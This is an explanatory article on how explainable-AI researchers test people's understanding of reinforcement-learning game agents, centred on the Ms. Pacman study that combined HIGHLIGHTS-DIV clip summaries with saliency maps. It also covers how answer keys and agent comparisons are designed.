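# Retrospection and agent-comparison tasks: testing whether people understand an AI agent's behaviour

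## What the two tasks ask and what they are meant to show

Retrospection tasks and agent-comparison tasks test whether people understand how an AI agent behaves. An agent here is a program that chooses a sequence of actions in an environment, such as a game or a road. Many agents learn their behaviour by trial and error and store it in a neural network, where people cannot read it directly. Researchers in explainable AI therefore build explanations, often short videos of the agent at work, and use these tasks to find out whether the explanations help people understand the agent. In a retrospection task, people who have watched an agent say what most influenced its actions or what its strategy was. In an agent-comparison task, people choose which of two or more agents performs better or suits a stated goal.

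In *Local and Global Explanations of Agent Behavior*, Huber, Weitz and colleagues (2020) gave participants both tasks using the arcade game Ms. Pacman. After learning the rules, each participant watched a video of five short clips of an agent playing the game. They described its strategy in a few words and ticked up to three objects that they thought mattered most to the agent, from a list of six: Pacman, normal pills, power pills, ghosts, blue ghosts and cherries. Later they watched videos of two agents and picked the one they would like to play on their behalf.

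In both tasks, participants give answers that researchers can mark right or wrong. Asking participants whether they understood would be easier, but people who feel satisfied with an explanation may still have a piecemeal or flawed understanding, as *Measures for explainable AI* (2023) points out. Gyevnar and Towers (2025) complain in *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning* that researchers often declare an explanation successful based on users' ratings, which only show what users think of it.

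### The game and the agent

Ms. Pacman suits these studies because anyone can learn it in a few minutes and agents can play it in visibly different ways. The player steers Pacman through a maze, eating pills and avoiding ghosts. In the Atari version that Huber and colleagues used, a normal pill is worth 10 points and a power pill 50. A power pill also turns the ghosts blue for a limited time, during which Pacman can eat them. The first ghost is worth 200 points and the next three are worth 400, 800 and 1,600. Cherries appear at random intervals, move through the maze and are worth 100. Eating one power pill and then all four ghosts earns 3,050 points, the same as 305 normal pills. *HIGHLIGHTS* (Amir and Amir, 2018) used a simpler version with at most four moves in each state and a flat 200 points per ghost.

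A state is the situation in the game at one moment, and a policy is the rule by which the agent picks an action in each state. Reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error method used to train these agents, adjusts the policy to maximise the agent's total reward. The reward function sets the reward for each action in each state, and it need not match the score on the screen. Huber and colleagues rewarded one of their agents only for eating power pills, so in training it got no reward for eating a blue ghost worth 1,600 points to a human player. A participant who assumes that every agent plays for points will misunderstand this agent's behaviour.

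The agents in both studies also estimate action values, known as Q-values. Q(s, a) is the agent's estimate of the total future reward it will collect if it takes action a in state s and follows its policy from then on, usually with later rewards counting for less. The agent learns these estimates during training, and they can be wrong.

### How HIGHLIGHTS picks the clips

Nobody can watch an agent in every state it might meet, and much of what it does is dull. Researchers therefore show people a summary, a short set of clips or states chosen to show how the agent behaves. The choice affects what people learn. Amir and Amir give the example of a summary that shows a self-driving car cruising along an open highway, which would tell a viewer very little about what the car does when another driver pulls into its lane.

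Their algorithm, HIGHLIGHTS, looks for states in which a wrong action would be costly by the agent's own estimates. It measures the importance of a state as the gap between the best and the worst action available there:

I(s) = max_a Q(s, a) − min_a Q(s, a)

With the settings from their experiments, the algorithm runs as follows.

1. Let the agent play 50 simulated games, and keep the latest 40 states and actions in memory throughout.
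2. At every step, compute the importance of the current state.
3. If the summary holds fewer than five clips, start a new clip around this state. If it already holds five, do so only when the state is more important than the least important one in the summary, and drop that one.
4. Wait ten more states before saving the clip. The viewer then sees 29 states of build-up, the important state itself and the ten that follow.
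5. After choosing a state, pass over the next 50 as candidates, so that clips do not overlap.

If the most important moments in a game all look alike, the summary will contain five near-copies of the same scene. HIGHLIGHTS-DIV, a variant from the same paper, addresses this by changing the comparison in step 3. It finds the state in the summary that is most similar to the new candidate and replaces that state if the candidate is more important. A moderately important scene can then stay in the summary as long as no similar scene is more important.

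Huber and colleagues had to change the importance formula when they moved to the Atari game, where the agent has nine actions to choose from. Some of these overlap: in many states "left" and "up-left" do the same thing, so an agent can learn to ignore one of them altogether. When the researchers counted actions, they found that two of their three agents were clearly biased against certain ones. An agent that hardly ever tries an action has little basis for estimating its value, and the estimate may be arbitrarily low. Amir and Amir had already warned that their measure might make no sense where there are many possible actions. Huber and colleagues replaced the worst action with the runner-up:

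I(s) = max_a Q(s, a) − second highest_a Q(s, a)

A small example with invented Q-values shows the effect. Say that the agent has almost never tried "down-right".

| State | Left | Right | Up | Down-right | Highest minus lowest | Highest minus second highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet junction | 50 | 49 | 47 | −10 | 60 | 1 |
| Ghost close by | 50 | 20 | 18 | 15 | 35 | 30 |

Pacman's choice of direction hardly matters at the quiet junction, yet the original formula ranks the junction above the encounter with the ghost, only because of one meaningless number. The later formula reverses the order, but it can also miss important situations. If "left" and "up-left" both lead to safety and the agent has learned a value of 50 for each, the gap between the best and second-best values is zero, however disastrous the other seven actions are.

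Huber and colleagues also ran HIGHLIGHTS-DIV on a recording instead of during play. They recorded 10,000 steps of each agent, ranked the states, and worked down the ranking, skipping any state too similar to one they had already chosen. To set the similarity threshold, they compared 1,000 random states with each other and took the third percentile of the results.

Both formulas base importance on the agent's own Q-values. Amir and Amir concede that a poorly trained agent may not identify the states that people would consider important. A weak agent may therefore get a poor summary, which is a problem if the summary is meant to help people see that the agent is weak.

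A summary is a global explanation because it covers behaviour across many situations. A saliency map is a local explanation, an overlay that marks the parts of the input that most influenced a single decision. Huber and colleagues made theirs by tracing back from the network's output for the chosen action, layer by layer, to the pixels that contributed most, and colouring those pixels green in the video.

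### Retrospection and mental models

Researchers use the retrospection task to study a person's mental model of the agent, which is their internal picture of how it works and what it will do. Researchers can't observe this model directly, so they have to elicit it. According to the literature review *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2019), a good mental model helps a user interpret and predict a system, simulate it mentally and know its limits.

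The usual reference for how to do this is *Metrics for Explainable AI*, a survey of measurement methods by Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues (2018). They hypothesise that good explanations give users a good mental model, which leads them to trust the system appropriately and perform well with it. The survey lists eleven ways of eliciting mental models, including thinking aloud, sorting cards and the retrospection task. Dodge and Burnett (2020) considered the same list and judged retrospection and prediction, in which people forecast what the system will do, the best suited to quantitative study. Huber and colleagues also cite the survey's recommendation, along with a 2019 study by Anderson and colleagues that had already used a retrospection task with reinforcement-learning agents.

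The survey and the Ms. Pacman study use the same name for different tasks. Hoffman and colleagues describe people who carry out a task themselves, such as diagnosing a fault, and afterwards recount their own reasoning, perhaps while watching a replay. Participants in the Ms. Pacman study watch an agent play and recount the agent's strategy. This difference matters because an engineer who explains how she found a fault is the best available source on her own reasoning, but she has no such authority on an agent's strategy and may be wrong about it. The researchers therefore need an answer key that gives the answers they count as right and the evidence for them.

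They also need to decide how to interpret "what mattered to the agent". It can refer to the things that bring the agent reward or to the parts of the screen that influence its choices, and these can differ. For example, the agent rewarded only for power pills may still choose its moves largely based on what is right around Pacman. Clips seem better suited to showing what an agent pursues, and saliency maps to showing what its decisions depend on.

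Researchers can ask the question openly or offer a list of answers. Open answers can be rich, but somebody has to transcribe and analyse them. Hoffman and colleagues note that a questionnaire takes less work, though designing a good one is "non-trivial". The Ms. Pacman study used a closed questionnaire, known as object selection, with a list of six objects. Hoffman and colleagues also note that people learn by explaining things to themselves. The retrospection task may therefore improve the mental model it is meant to measure, and a participant who has described one agent may watch the next more closely.

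### Comparison and appropriate trust

The comparison task is meant to test trust. The idea comes from research on automation such as autopilots and driver assistance, where people must decide when to leave a job to the machine. Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in Automation*, distinguish two ways of getting this wrong. Misuse occurs when people rely on automation in ways that violate its critical assumptions, and disuse when they reject what it can do. An example of disuse is a driver who keeps hold of the wheel even though the car would drive more safely by itself, which Kraus et al. (2019), in *The more you know*, attribute to distrust. Trust is appropriate when it matches what the system can do. It matters most when, as Lee and See put it, complexity makes "a complete understanding of the automation impractical", as it does for almost anyone watching a neural network play a game.

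Huber and colleagues ask participants which of two agents should play on their behalf, rather than whether they trust an agent. They take the choice to show which agent the participant considers more reliable. Amir and Amir had asked the same question in the first HIGHLIGHTS experiments, using agents whose average scores they knew. Huber and colleagues also cite a precedent from work on image classifiers, programs that assign labels to pictures. Selvaraju and colleagues had tested whether their saliency method, Grad-CAM, helped people choose the better of two classifiers. The question is harder for agents because a classifier finishes its task with each picture, whereas an agent's merit emerges over a whole game, of which the viewer sees only brief excerpts.

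A participant can also pick the better agent without trusting it appropriately, for example by believing that it never gets caught. Hoffman and colleagues stress that a user may rightly trust a system for some tasks and mistrust it for others, which a single choice between two agents can't capture. The choice also depends on what "better" means. Someone may understand that one agent goes only for power pills and choose the other agent for that very reason.

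### When a right answer is evidence of understanding

In both tasks, when a participant answers correctly, the researchers conclude that she understands the agent or that her trust in it is well placed. How much the answer supports that conclusion depends on how likely she was to give it without any understanding of the agent.

A correct answer is weaker evidence of understanding if the videos give the answer away. Suppose, for illustration, that 50 of 100 participants understand two agents, and that 90% of those 50 pick the better one. If the other 50 guess at random, 45 people answer correctly with understanding and 25 without it, so a person who answers correctly has a 64% chance of understanding the agents. Now suppose the videos show the weaker agent dying, and 80% of the participants who don't understand the agents choose the other one for that reason. Then 45 people still answer correctly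 with understanding, but 40 do so without it, and the chance falls to 53%, compared with 50% before anyone answered.

Participants can also take shortcuts in object selection. Someone who has just read that a blue ghost can be worth 1,600 points may tick blue ghosts without watching the clips, and has a good chance of being right if the agent was trained on the game score. The same guess is wrong for the agent rewarded only for power pills, so that agent provides a better test. Gyevnar and Towers list ease of guessing among the drawbacks of another task, in which people predict an agent's next action.

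People can perform well with a system they don't understand. Hoffman and colleagues cite research by Berry and Broadbent in which operators controlled a simulated industrial process well, although their understanding of it was limited or even incorrect. Hoffman and colleagues therefore recommend using more than one method. They also treat the claim that good performance indicates a good mental model as a hypothesis to test.

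Likewise, a wrong answer counts against understanding only if a person who understood the agent would have answered differently. Someone with an excellent mental model of the agent will lose points if the answer key is mistaken, or if they take "important" to mean what the agent's choices depend on when the researchers meant what its reward depends on.

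## A complete study that used both tasks

Huber and colleagues wanted to know whether it helps people more to watch an agent in well-chosen situations or to see which parts of the screen its decisions depend on. They combined HIGHLIGHTS-DIV summaries with saliency maps in what they believed was the first user study to join global and local explanations for reinforcement-learning agents. They posted a preprint in 2020 and published the final article in the journal Artificial Intelligence in 2021.

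### Three agents and four kinds of video

The researchers trained three agents with the same algorithm, for 5 million steps each, and changed only the reward function. The regular agent received reward for anything that raised the game score, and the power pill agent only for eating power pills. The fear-ghosts agent also received reward for raising the game score, but it received a penalty of 100 whenever a ghost caught it. This penalty only strengthens a reason the regular agent already has to avoid ghosts, since getting caught cuts off future reward.

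Four groups of 33 or 34 people each saw a different version of the videos. For two groups, HIGHLIGHTS-DIV picked the clips. For the other two, the researchers drew moments at random from recordings of the same agents, so common situations turned up more often. (The preprint by Huber and colleagues calls these summaries random, while the journal article calls them likelihood-based.) Under each selection method, one group saw plain clips and the other saw the same moments with a green saliency map over every image.

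No group saw saliency maps without a summary. A map explains a decision at a particular moment, so somebody has to choose the moment first, and the researchers also wanted to study that choice.

Each video contained five clips, and each clip showed a chosen state with the ten states before it and the ten after. The agent picked a new action every four frames and the videos ran at 30 frames per second, so each clip lasted about three seconds and each video showed about 14 seconds of play. The choice of clips could make such a difference because the videos were so short.

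### From the tutorial to the last question

The researchers recruited participants through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small paid jobs online. They accepted workers from the US, the UK and Canada with an approval rate above 97%, and excluded colour-blind people, who might not see the green overlay. The number of participants is 133 in the journal article and 134 in the preprint. Both report 402 answers to each question that participants answered three times, which is consistent with 134 participants.

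Few of the participants were experts. Most had last played Pacman more than five years earlier. Of the 104 who reported some experience with AI, 78 said they knew it from the media and 14 said they did research on it.

A participant went through the study in this order:

1. She answered questions about her age, her gender, her experience with Pacman and her views on AI.
2. She read the rules, played the game herself and took a quiz on it. She could continue only once she had answered every question correctly.
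3. She read about the videos and took a second quiz. In the groups with saliency maps, this part also explained the green overlay.
4. She watched a video of each agent, in random order. After each one she described the agent's strategy, ticked up to three objects, rated her confidence and explained her answer.
5. She rated how satisfied she was with the videos as a help in analysing the agents.
6. She saw the agents in pairs, again in random order, which made three comparisons. Each time she picked the agent she would like to play on her behalf, rated her confidence and gave her reasons.
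7. She rated the videos again, this time as a help in choosing between agents.

All participants did the retrospection task first, so they had already watched all three agents and tried to describe each one's strategy before they compared two agents.

The researchers paid participants $4 plus 10 cents for each correct answer, so getting all three comparisons right earned 30 cents more than getting them all wrong.

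Huber and colleagues had predicted that HIGHLIGHTS-DIV clips and saliency maps would each improve performance on both tasks. They expected the clips to help more with comparing agents, because clips show how well an agent acts, and the maps to help more with retrospection, because maps show what information the agent uses to make decisions. They also expected that, in the retrospection task, people with saliency maps would be more likely to name Pacman, whose surroundings were the agents' main source of information, and people with HIGHLIGHTS-DIV clips would be more likely to name things the agents pursued, such as power pills and blue ghosts.

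### What the retrospection task found

In object selection, participants gained points for objects that matched the answer key and lost points for objects that didn't. The researchers excluded five people who had not watched enough of the videos, then added up each remaining person's points across the three agents. The table also shows average satisfaction on a scale from 1 to 5.

| Clips | Saliency maps | Mean object-selection score | 95% confidence interval | Mean satisfaction |
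|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | No | 1.50 | 0.92 to 2.06 | 3.17 |
| Random | Yes | 0.73 | 0.13 to 1.31 | 3.12 |
| HIGHLIGHTS-DIV | No | 2.50 | 1.89 to 3.03 | 3.63 |
| HIGHLIGHTS-DIV | Yes | 2.55 | 2.02 to 3.06 | 3.52 |

Without saliency maps, HIGHLIGHTS-DIV clips raised the mean score from 1.5 to 2.5 (p = 0.008, where p is the probability of a result at least this strong if the clips made no difference). The effect size was 0.34 on a scale from −1 to 1, which means that a random person who saw HIGHLIGHTS-DIV clips will outscore a random person from the other group about 67% of the time, counting a tie as half. The one-point gain is modest, equal to one more right object or one fewer wrong one across three questionnaires.

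With saliency maps the gap was much wider, 2.55 for HIGHLIGHTS-DIV against 0.73 for random clips (p = 0.00003, effect size 0.58). It grew because the score for random clips fell by half when the researchers added maps, while the HIGHLIGHTS-DIV score hardly changed. The wider gap therefore doesn't show that good clips and saliency maps reinforce each other.

Huber and colleagues tested only whether maps raised the score (p = 0.965 for random clips and 0.514 for HIGHLIGHTS-DIV clips), not whether they lowered it. If the maps did lower it, the reason may be that a random clip usually shows Pacman in a quiet part of the maze, where a green patch around him draws attention to whatever pills happen to be nearby. The study doesn't test this explanation.

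Saliency maps did better in the written descriptions. A coder from outside the research team sorted the descriptions into categories, which the researchers then marked as right, neutral or wrong for each agent. Among people who saw HIGHLIGHTS-DIV clips, the mean score was 1.50 without maps and 2.13 with them (p = 0.088, effect size 0.195). The p-value is above the usual 0.05 threshold, and the researchers call the result only "marginally significant". They note that a 2019 study by Anderson and colleagues found a similar advantage for saliency maps in a strategy-description task (p = 0.086). The two results are worth following up, but they don't establish that the maps help.

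(Anyone who looks up these scores may notice that a caption in the journal article assigns them to the comparison task. The extended abstract that Huber and colleagues published in 2022 places them in the retrospection task, where participants wrote the descriptions.)

The descriptions seem to have improved mostly because people with saliency maps more often wrote that the agent paid attention to the area around Pacman. This difference was less clear in how often people ticked "Pacman" on the list. The researchers suggest that people without maps also knew Pacman was important, most likely because he had been important to them when they played. A tick could therefore mean either that the agent got its information from there or simply that Pacman was the character the participant had controlled, whereas the written answers could distinguish between the two.

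People who saw HIGHLIGHTS-DIV clips identified the agents' goals correctly more often, both on the list and in their own words. One participant wrote, "Pacman wanted those ghosts!" So the results fit the two narrower predictions fairly well, although the researchers support them with charts of how often people gave each answer rather than with significance tests.

### What the comparison task found

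The article reports results for the groups without saliency maps as correct choices out of three (2.1 against 1.63) and for the groups with maps as rates (0.71 against 0.65). A score of 2.1 out of three is a rate of 0.70, almost the same as 0.71. Here are all four groups on both scales, excluding 11 people who didn't watch enough of the videos.

| Clips | Saliency maps | Correct out of three | Correct choices | 95% confidence interval |
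|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | No | 1.63 | 54% | 45% to 64% |
| Random | Yes | 1.95 | 65% | 54% to 75% |
| HIGHLIGHTS-DIV | No | 2.10 | 70% | 61% to 78% |
| HIGHLIGHTS-DIV | Yes | 2.13 | 71% | 60% to 82% |

Random guessing would be right 50% of the time on average. That figure lies inside the interval for people who saw plain random clips, so the study gives no good evidence that they could tell the better agent from the worse one. People who saw plain HIGHLIGHTS-DIV clips clearly could, though they still chose the worse agent in three comparisons out of ten. The difference between the two groups had a p-value of 0.014 and an effect size of 0.30.

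Among people with saliency maps, HIGHLIGHTS-DIV clips added only six percentage points (p = 0.180, effect size 0.13). The clips may have helped here too, but a gain this small could be due to chance in a study of this size.

The table also shows that adding saliency maps to random clips raised the rate by 11 points, not far below the 16 points gained by replacing random clips with HIGHLIGHTS-DIV clips. The gain from the maps was again only marginally significant (p = 0.062, effect size 0.21). Adding maps to HIGHLIGHTS-DIV clips made practically no difference, changing the rate by one point (p = 0.307).

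After the retrospection task, people who had seen HIGHLIGHTS-DIV clips were significantly more satisfied than people who had seen random ones, both without saliency maps (p = 0.021) and with them (p = 0.035). After the comparison task, these differences were no longer significant, even though HIGHLIGHTS-DIV clips without maps had helped people choose better. If the researchers had relied on satisfaction ratings alone, they would have missed this effect, the clearest in the comparison task. Saliency maps made no significant difference to satisfaction after either task.

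### What participants wrote about the saliency maps

Participants had to justify their answers, and most cited what the agent did in the game. In the groups with saliency maps, fewer than one in three justifications in the retrospection task mentioned the green highlighting, and the share was even lower in the comparison task. This makes it harder to attribute the 11-point gain with random clips to the maps. The maps may have influenced people who did not mention them, or the gain may be partly due to chance.

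One participant complained that the highlights "didn't seem to help much", another that the green area should have been bigger or more prominent, and a third that there was something of a learning curve. Such comments led Huber and colleagues to suggest that saliency maps are hard to follow in a moving video. Earlier user studies had mostly shown them on still images. The researchers had already tried to make the overlay calmer by using a method that highlights fewer areas and by blending each map into the next. Participants could also pause the video at any time, but these measures don't seem to have been enough. After two further user studies, Huber concluded in *Towards a Combined Local and Global Explanation Framework for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) that interactive presentation works better than video.

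A person can also see a saliency map clearly and still draw the wrong conclusion from it. In pilot studies, some people thought an agent was good because its attention was spread over many parts of the screen, which they took to mean that it was considering more. In fact, its attention was spread out because it had not yet learned what was important. Similarly, one participant in the main study did not know whether to prefer an AI that "looked" around the board or one that concentrated on a small area. These people understood what the green patches stood for, but they lacked the background knowledge to tell whether a pattern of patches was a good sign, and the quiz had not given them that knowledge.

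People with such knowledge may do better. Nineteen participants had taken a course on AI or done research on it, and 17 of them remained in the comparison analysis. Those shown saliency maps averaged 2.25 correct choices out of three with random clips and 2.5 with HIGHLIGHTS-DIV clips. Those shown HIGHLIGHTS-DIV clips without maps averaged only 1.6. This fits the researchers' suggestion that raw saliency maps are better suited to debugging than to ordinary users. But each average comes from only four or five people, and the researchers had not planned the analysis, so they rightly treat it only as a suggestion.

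The maps themselves may also be flawed. Huber and colleagues tested them by replacing the network's learned weights with random ones, layer by layer. The maps did depend on what the network had learned, but too little on the final layers, which turn what the network has detected on the screen into a value for each action. As a result, a map can look much the same whichever action it is meant to explain, and may not show a viewer why the agent went left rather than right.

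In the retrospection task, people who saw plain HIGHLIGHTS-DIV clips were slightly more confident than the others and spent less time on each agent, but they also gave the most answers without a proper justification (0.66 per person, against 0.38 in the next-highest group). This pattern did not recur in the comparison task. The researchers offer no explanation and treat it as a question for further study.

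### How the researchers interpret the results

Huber and colleagues conclude that the choice of clips mattered more than adding saliency maps. The object-selection scores support this strongly and the comparison scores moderately. For retrospection, they had predicted the opposite, and they reject that hypothesis. They also found no significant support for their prediction that maps would improve performance on both tasks.

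They still think combining the two is promising, because clips convey an agent's intentions and saliency maps convey its attention. They also point out that participants who had both scored highest, but the lead over plain HIGHLIGHTS-DIV clips was only 0.05 points in object selection and one percentage point in the comparison task. The only sizeable lead was in the written descriptions, where p was 0.088.

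The researchers also give opposite explanations for the two marginal results. In the retrospection task, maps seemed to help only alongside HIGHLIGHTS-DIV clips, and the researchers infer that a map is useful only if it accompanies a well-chosen moment. In the comparison task, maps seemed to help only alongside random clips, and the researchers suggest that people with good clips had less reason to use the maps. Both explanations could be right, since the tasks require different things, but one or both effects may be noise. Settling the matter would take a new study in which the researchers predicted the pattern in advance.

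The researchers acknowledge that they used only one game and tested only one way of choosing clips with one kind of saliency map. They expect the trouble with saliency maps to carry over to other versions, because most of it came from how people had to read the maps, not from how the algorithm computed them. They would also like to repeat the work in a real setting such as healthcare.

The journal article adds that nobody can yet establish for certain what an agent's reasoning is, a limit that is more serious for the retrospection task. Huber and colleagues approximated that reasoning by giving the agents different reward functions and checking whether participants could tell the results apart. They acknowledge that an agent trained to eat power pills may not look at power pills the way a person would. They take the saliency maps' failure to help people identify the agents' goals as a sign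 that the agents paid no direct attention to those goals.

That last inference is doubtful, because most participants never mentioned the maps, and people who ignore a map will learn nothing from it, whether or not it highlights the goal. The worry behind it is still valid, and the researchers suggest that future studies of saliency maps might do better with agents that differ in something other than their rewards.

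## Choosing the agents and fixing the right answers

Researchers can mark an answer right or wrong only if they already know how their agents differ. So they create the difference themselves, and how they create it determines what the study can test.

### Ways to make agents differ

The simplest way to produce agents of different quality is to stop training some of them early. Amir and Amir made low-, medium- and high-quality Ms. Pacman agents by varying the number of training episodes (complete games). Such agents suit a comparison task because they have the same reward function but differ in how well they play. They are poorly suited to retrospection, because an answer key based on rewards would be the same for all three, and a participant could get full marks by repeating one answer without telling the agents apart. A barely trained agent may also have no strategy to describe.

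Changing the reward function produces agents that behave differently in kind. Huber, Demmler and colleagues (2023), in *GANterfactual-RL*, used Ms. Pacman again, with rewards that separate the agents more sharply than those used in 2020. The blue-ghost agent trained on the ordinary game score, and the power pill agent got reward only for power pills. The fear-ghosts agent got a reward of 1 for every step in which no ghost killed it. It got nothing for eating pills or blue ghosts, which the 2020 fear-ghosts agent was still rewarded for. It also used a different learning algorithm from the other two agents and trained for 10 million steps instead of 5 million. These training differences don't matter for testing whether people can tell the agents apart, but they mean that the rewards alone may not explain the differences in behaviour.

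Researchers can also change what an agent perceives. Sequeira and Gervasio (2020), in *Interestingness Elements for Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, used Frogger, a game in which a frog has to cross a road and then a river. One agent could see cars in its own lane up to 60 pixels away, and another up to 140. The agent that could see further played worse, reaching level 2.0 on average, against 4.6 for the other. Cars hit it less often, but it crossed the road so cautiously that it ran out of moves 3,027 times in 2,000 games, against 14 times for the other agent. Someone who knew only that one agent could see further might well have picked it as the better player.

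Researchers can also plant a misleading cue, as they have for agents that play Breakout. If a coloured square in the corner of the screen shows the best move throughout training, the agent learns to follow the square and plays very well as long as it is there. A video of its play then looks like that of a skilled agent. Such an agent tests whether an explanation reveals that the decisions depend on the square, even though the good play suggests skill. The researchers can confirm the flaw by removing the square.

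### The agent that could not see its own ship

If researchers hide an object from an agent, they know for certain that the agent can't see it, but it's hard to find an object they can hide without visibly changing how the agent plays. In *Counterfactual State Explanations for Reinforcement Learning Agents via Generative Deep Learning*, Olson, Khanna and colleagues (2021) tried hiding several objects in Space Invaders, where the player moves a ship, or laser cannon, along the bottom of the screen and shoots at approaching aliens.

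When the researchers hid half the screen, the agent played only in the visible half. When they hid the bullets, it spent most of the game under the barriers. No agent learned to play well without seeing the aliens. Hiding the barriers had no effect, because the agent learned during training where they were. In the end, the researchers hid the ship itself. This agent took 160 million game steps to train, but its average score almost equalled a normal agent's, and people could not tell the two apart by watching.

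Sixty people who were not experts in machine learning played the game for five minutes and watched each agent play one full game. Then they said which agent had a malfunction, with "can't tell" as a third option, and which of four objects it was blind to. Next they went through 20 screenshots, each paired with a counterfactual, a changed version of the scene meant to show when the agent would have acted differently. For half the participants, a neural network generated the counterfactuals. The other half saw the most similar real frames in which the agent had chosen another action, taken from a record of 25 million game steps. For every screenshot, participants ticked the objects they thought the agent paid attention to. Finally, they saw a tally of their ticks and answered the two questions again.

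| Counterfactuals | Found the flawed agent, before | After | Named the flaw, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generated | 57% | 90% | 0% | 60% |
| Real frames | 63% | 47% | 0% | 17% |

Someone who guessed both the agent and the flaw would be right 12.5% of the time, so 17% is barely better than chance. Both groups saw a tally and had the same extra time to think, but only one improved, so the generated pictures must account for at least some of the gain. The article contradicts itself about the real frames. It reports a significant improvement in finding the flawed agent (p = 0.0009) in one place and a fall from 63% to 47% (p = 0.143) in another. The counts, 19 people out of 30 before and 14 after, match the fall, which could be due to chance. All 60 participants said the explanations were useful, including those who had done worse with them.

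The generated pictures exposed the flaw because the flawed agent's ship never moved in any of them. Huber and colleagues (2023) point out that a participant only has to notice this and needn't work out any strategy. The researchers also fed pictures made with this method back to the two Space Invaders agents, which switched to the intended action in only 17% to 18% of cases. Most of the pictures were therefore poor counterfactuals, even though they exposed the flaw. Hiding an object from an agent tests whether people can find out what the agent doesn't see, but success is little evidence that they know what it is trying to do.

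Even here, the answer key is certain only about what the agent could see. "The agent cannot see its ship" is a safe right answer, but "The ship's position does not matter to the agent" is not, because the agent could see bullets. Its own bullets start from the ship, so they may have given it some indication of where the ship was.

### Why the reward function is an imperfect answer key

For agents with different rewards, the reward function is an obvious but fallible answer key. It affects the policy only through training, so an agent rewarded only for power pills may still learn to prioritise something else. Huber and colleagues wrote in 2023 that the reward function "only indirectly specifies the agent's goals".

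One of the Frogger agents behaved very differently from what its reward function would suggest. Sequeira and Gervasio gave it 5,000 points for every lilypad it reached on the far side of the river and took away 10,000 if it died in the water. An answer key based on these rewards would list lilypads among the things that mattered most. But in 2,000 test games the agent never reached a lilypad, and it never died in the water because it never jumped in. It stayed on the near side until cars had hit it or it had run out of moves. Part of the reason was its initial value estimates, which are separate from the reward function. The researchers set them to zero, compared with 5,000 for the other agents, and this gave it less reason to explore.

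Another problem is that when objects occur together, it can be unclear which one the agent is pursuing. In the Atari maze, Pacman has to eat at least one normal pill directly before reaching a power pill. The agent rewarded for power pills may therefore have learned to head for either the power pills or the stretch of normal pills that leads to them. Neither the reward function nor a short clip can show which it learned.

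The ordinary game score is an even vaguer guide because it rewards nearly everything. The blue-ghost agent in the 2023 study is named after the objects worth most, but it averaged only 2,035.6 points per game. Eating one power pill and then all four ghosts is worth more than that, so the agent must have done this less than once per game on average. It may still have chased one or two ghosts at a time. Someone would have to count the blue ghosts it ate to know whether they were its focus.

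An object can also inform an agent's decisions without being a goal, as Pacman himself does. In 2020, Huber and colleagues counted him as a right answer for all three agents, but in 2023 ticking Pacman did not affect the score. The later rule suits a question about goals. If researchers ask what the agent's decisions depend on, Pacman should count as a right answer.

### Checking the key

The most direct check is to count what the agent does. Sequeira and Gervasio recorded how much time each Frogger agent spent in each region of the screen and how often it died there. They used these counts to set the correct answers to two questions: where each player spends more time and where it needs more practice.

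The counts are a good basis for the right answer to the question about time, but a doubtful one for the question about practice. The researchers counted only deaths and left out lives lost by running out of moves. For the agent with the long view, this excluded 3,027 of 4,326 lost lives, or 70%. The agent that avoided water had no river deaths, which suggests that it needed no practice there. Yet the researchers write that its greatest difficulty was jumping onto the logs in the river, so a participant who understood this would have disagreed with the answer key.

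Counts also don't separate goals from by-products. The power pill agent of 2023 averaged 1,488 points, which would have taken almost 30 power pills to earn from those alone, so it presumably ate many other things on the way. A more informative count would be how often it skipped nearby pills or blue ghosts to reach a power pill further away.

To find out whether an object influences the agent's choices, researchers can remove or move it and see whether the agent acts differently. The 2023 study opens with an example: Pacman doesn't take the shortest route to a pill, but does so in a version of the scene without the ghost, which suggests that the ghost was the reason. For an answer key, researchers would repeat this in many recorded states:

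1. Erase the ghost from all four of the recent frames that the agent receives as input.
2. Run the policy on the edited frames and note whether the action changes.
3. Erase an equally large patch of empty corridor from the original frames and run the policy again.
4. Compare how often the two edits change the action.

Suppose that erasing the ghost changes the agent's action in 300 of 1,000 states. If erasing empty corridor changes the action in only 20, the ghost clearly matters. If erasing corridor changes it in 250, the agent is mostly reacting to a picture unlike any it met in training. It makes more sense to move Pacman himself than to erase him. Either edit shows what a decision depends on, but researchers still have to look at the new action to judge whether the agent was chasing the object or avoiding it.

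Hiding an object throughout training is a different test from hiding it only after training. The Space Invaders agent that never saw the barriers learned to play without them, but an agent that had always seen them might still rely on them.

Writing the key early and involving more than one person also helps. In 2020, two of the researchers who had trained the Ms. Pacman agents scored every object for every agent before the study started, so they could not fit the key to the participants' answers. But both knew the reward functions and could have made the same mistake. A colleague who hasn't seen the reward functions could watch full games and fill in the key independently. If the keys differ on an item, the researchers can run more checks or drop it.

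### Which agent is better

The comparison task also needs an answer key, and here researchers can get it by measuring the agents' performance. In 2020, Huber and colleagues ranked their agents by average score over the same 10,000 recorded steps that the clips came from. In 2023, they had each agent play 50 games and measured survival as well as score.

| Agent (2023) | Mean score | Mean survival in steps |
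|---|---|---|
| Blue-ghost | 2,035.6 | 708.36 |
| Power pill | 1,488 | 696.4 |
| Fear-ghosts | 944.4 | 6,490.16 |

The fear-ghosts agent survived about nine times as long as the others but scored the fewest points. Which agent is better therefore depends on the goal, and the researchers asked two questions about each pair: which agent should play to get more points, and which should play to survive longer. When the pair includes the fear-ghosts agent, the two questions have different right answers. The researchers note that people often assume an agent that survives longer will also collect more points. Anyone who relies on that assumption for these pairs will get one of the two questions wrong.

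Asking two questions about each of the three pairs of agents makes six comparisons, but the researchers scored only five. They dropped the question of whether the blue-ghost agent or the power pill agent survives longer, because their average survival times were only 12 steps apart.

### How many games it takes

Whether a gap of 12 steps means anything depends on how much survival varies from game to game. The 2023 study reports averages without this spread, so assume for illustration that both agents have a standard deviation of 200 steps. If each agent plays n games, the standard error of the difference between their averages is

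SE = SD × √(2/n)

With 50 games each, the standard error is 200 × 0.2 = 40 steps. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors, or about 78 steps, either way. The true gap could be anything from 90 steps in favour of the blue-ghost agent to 66 in favour of the power pill agent, so the researchers were right to drop the question.

To shrink the margin to the size of the gap, each agent would have to play

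n = 2 × (1.96 × SD / gap)² = 2 × (1.96 × 200 / 12)² ≈ 2,130 games.

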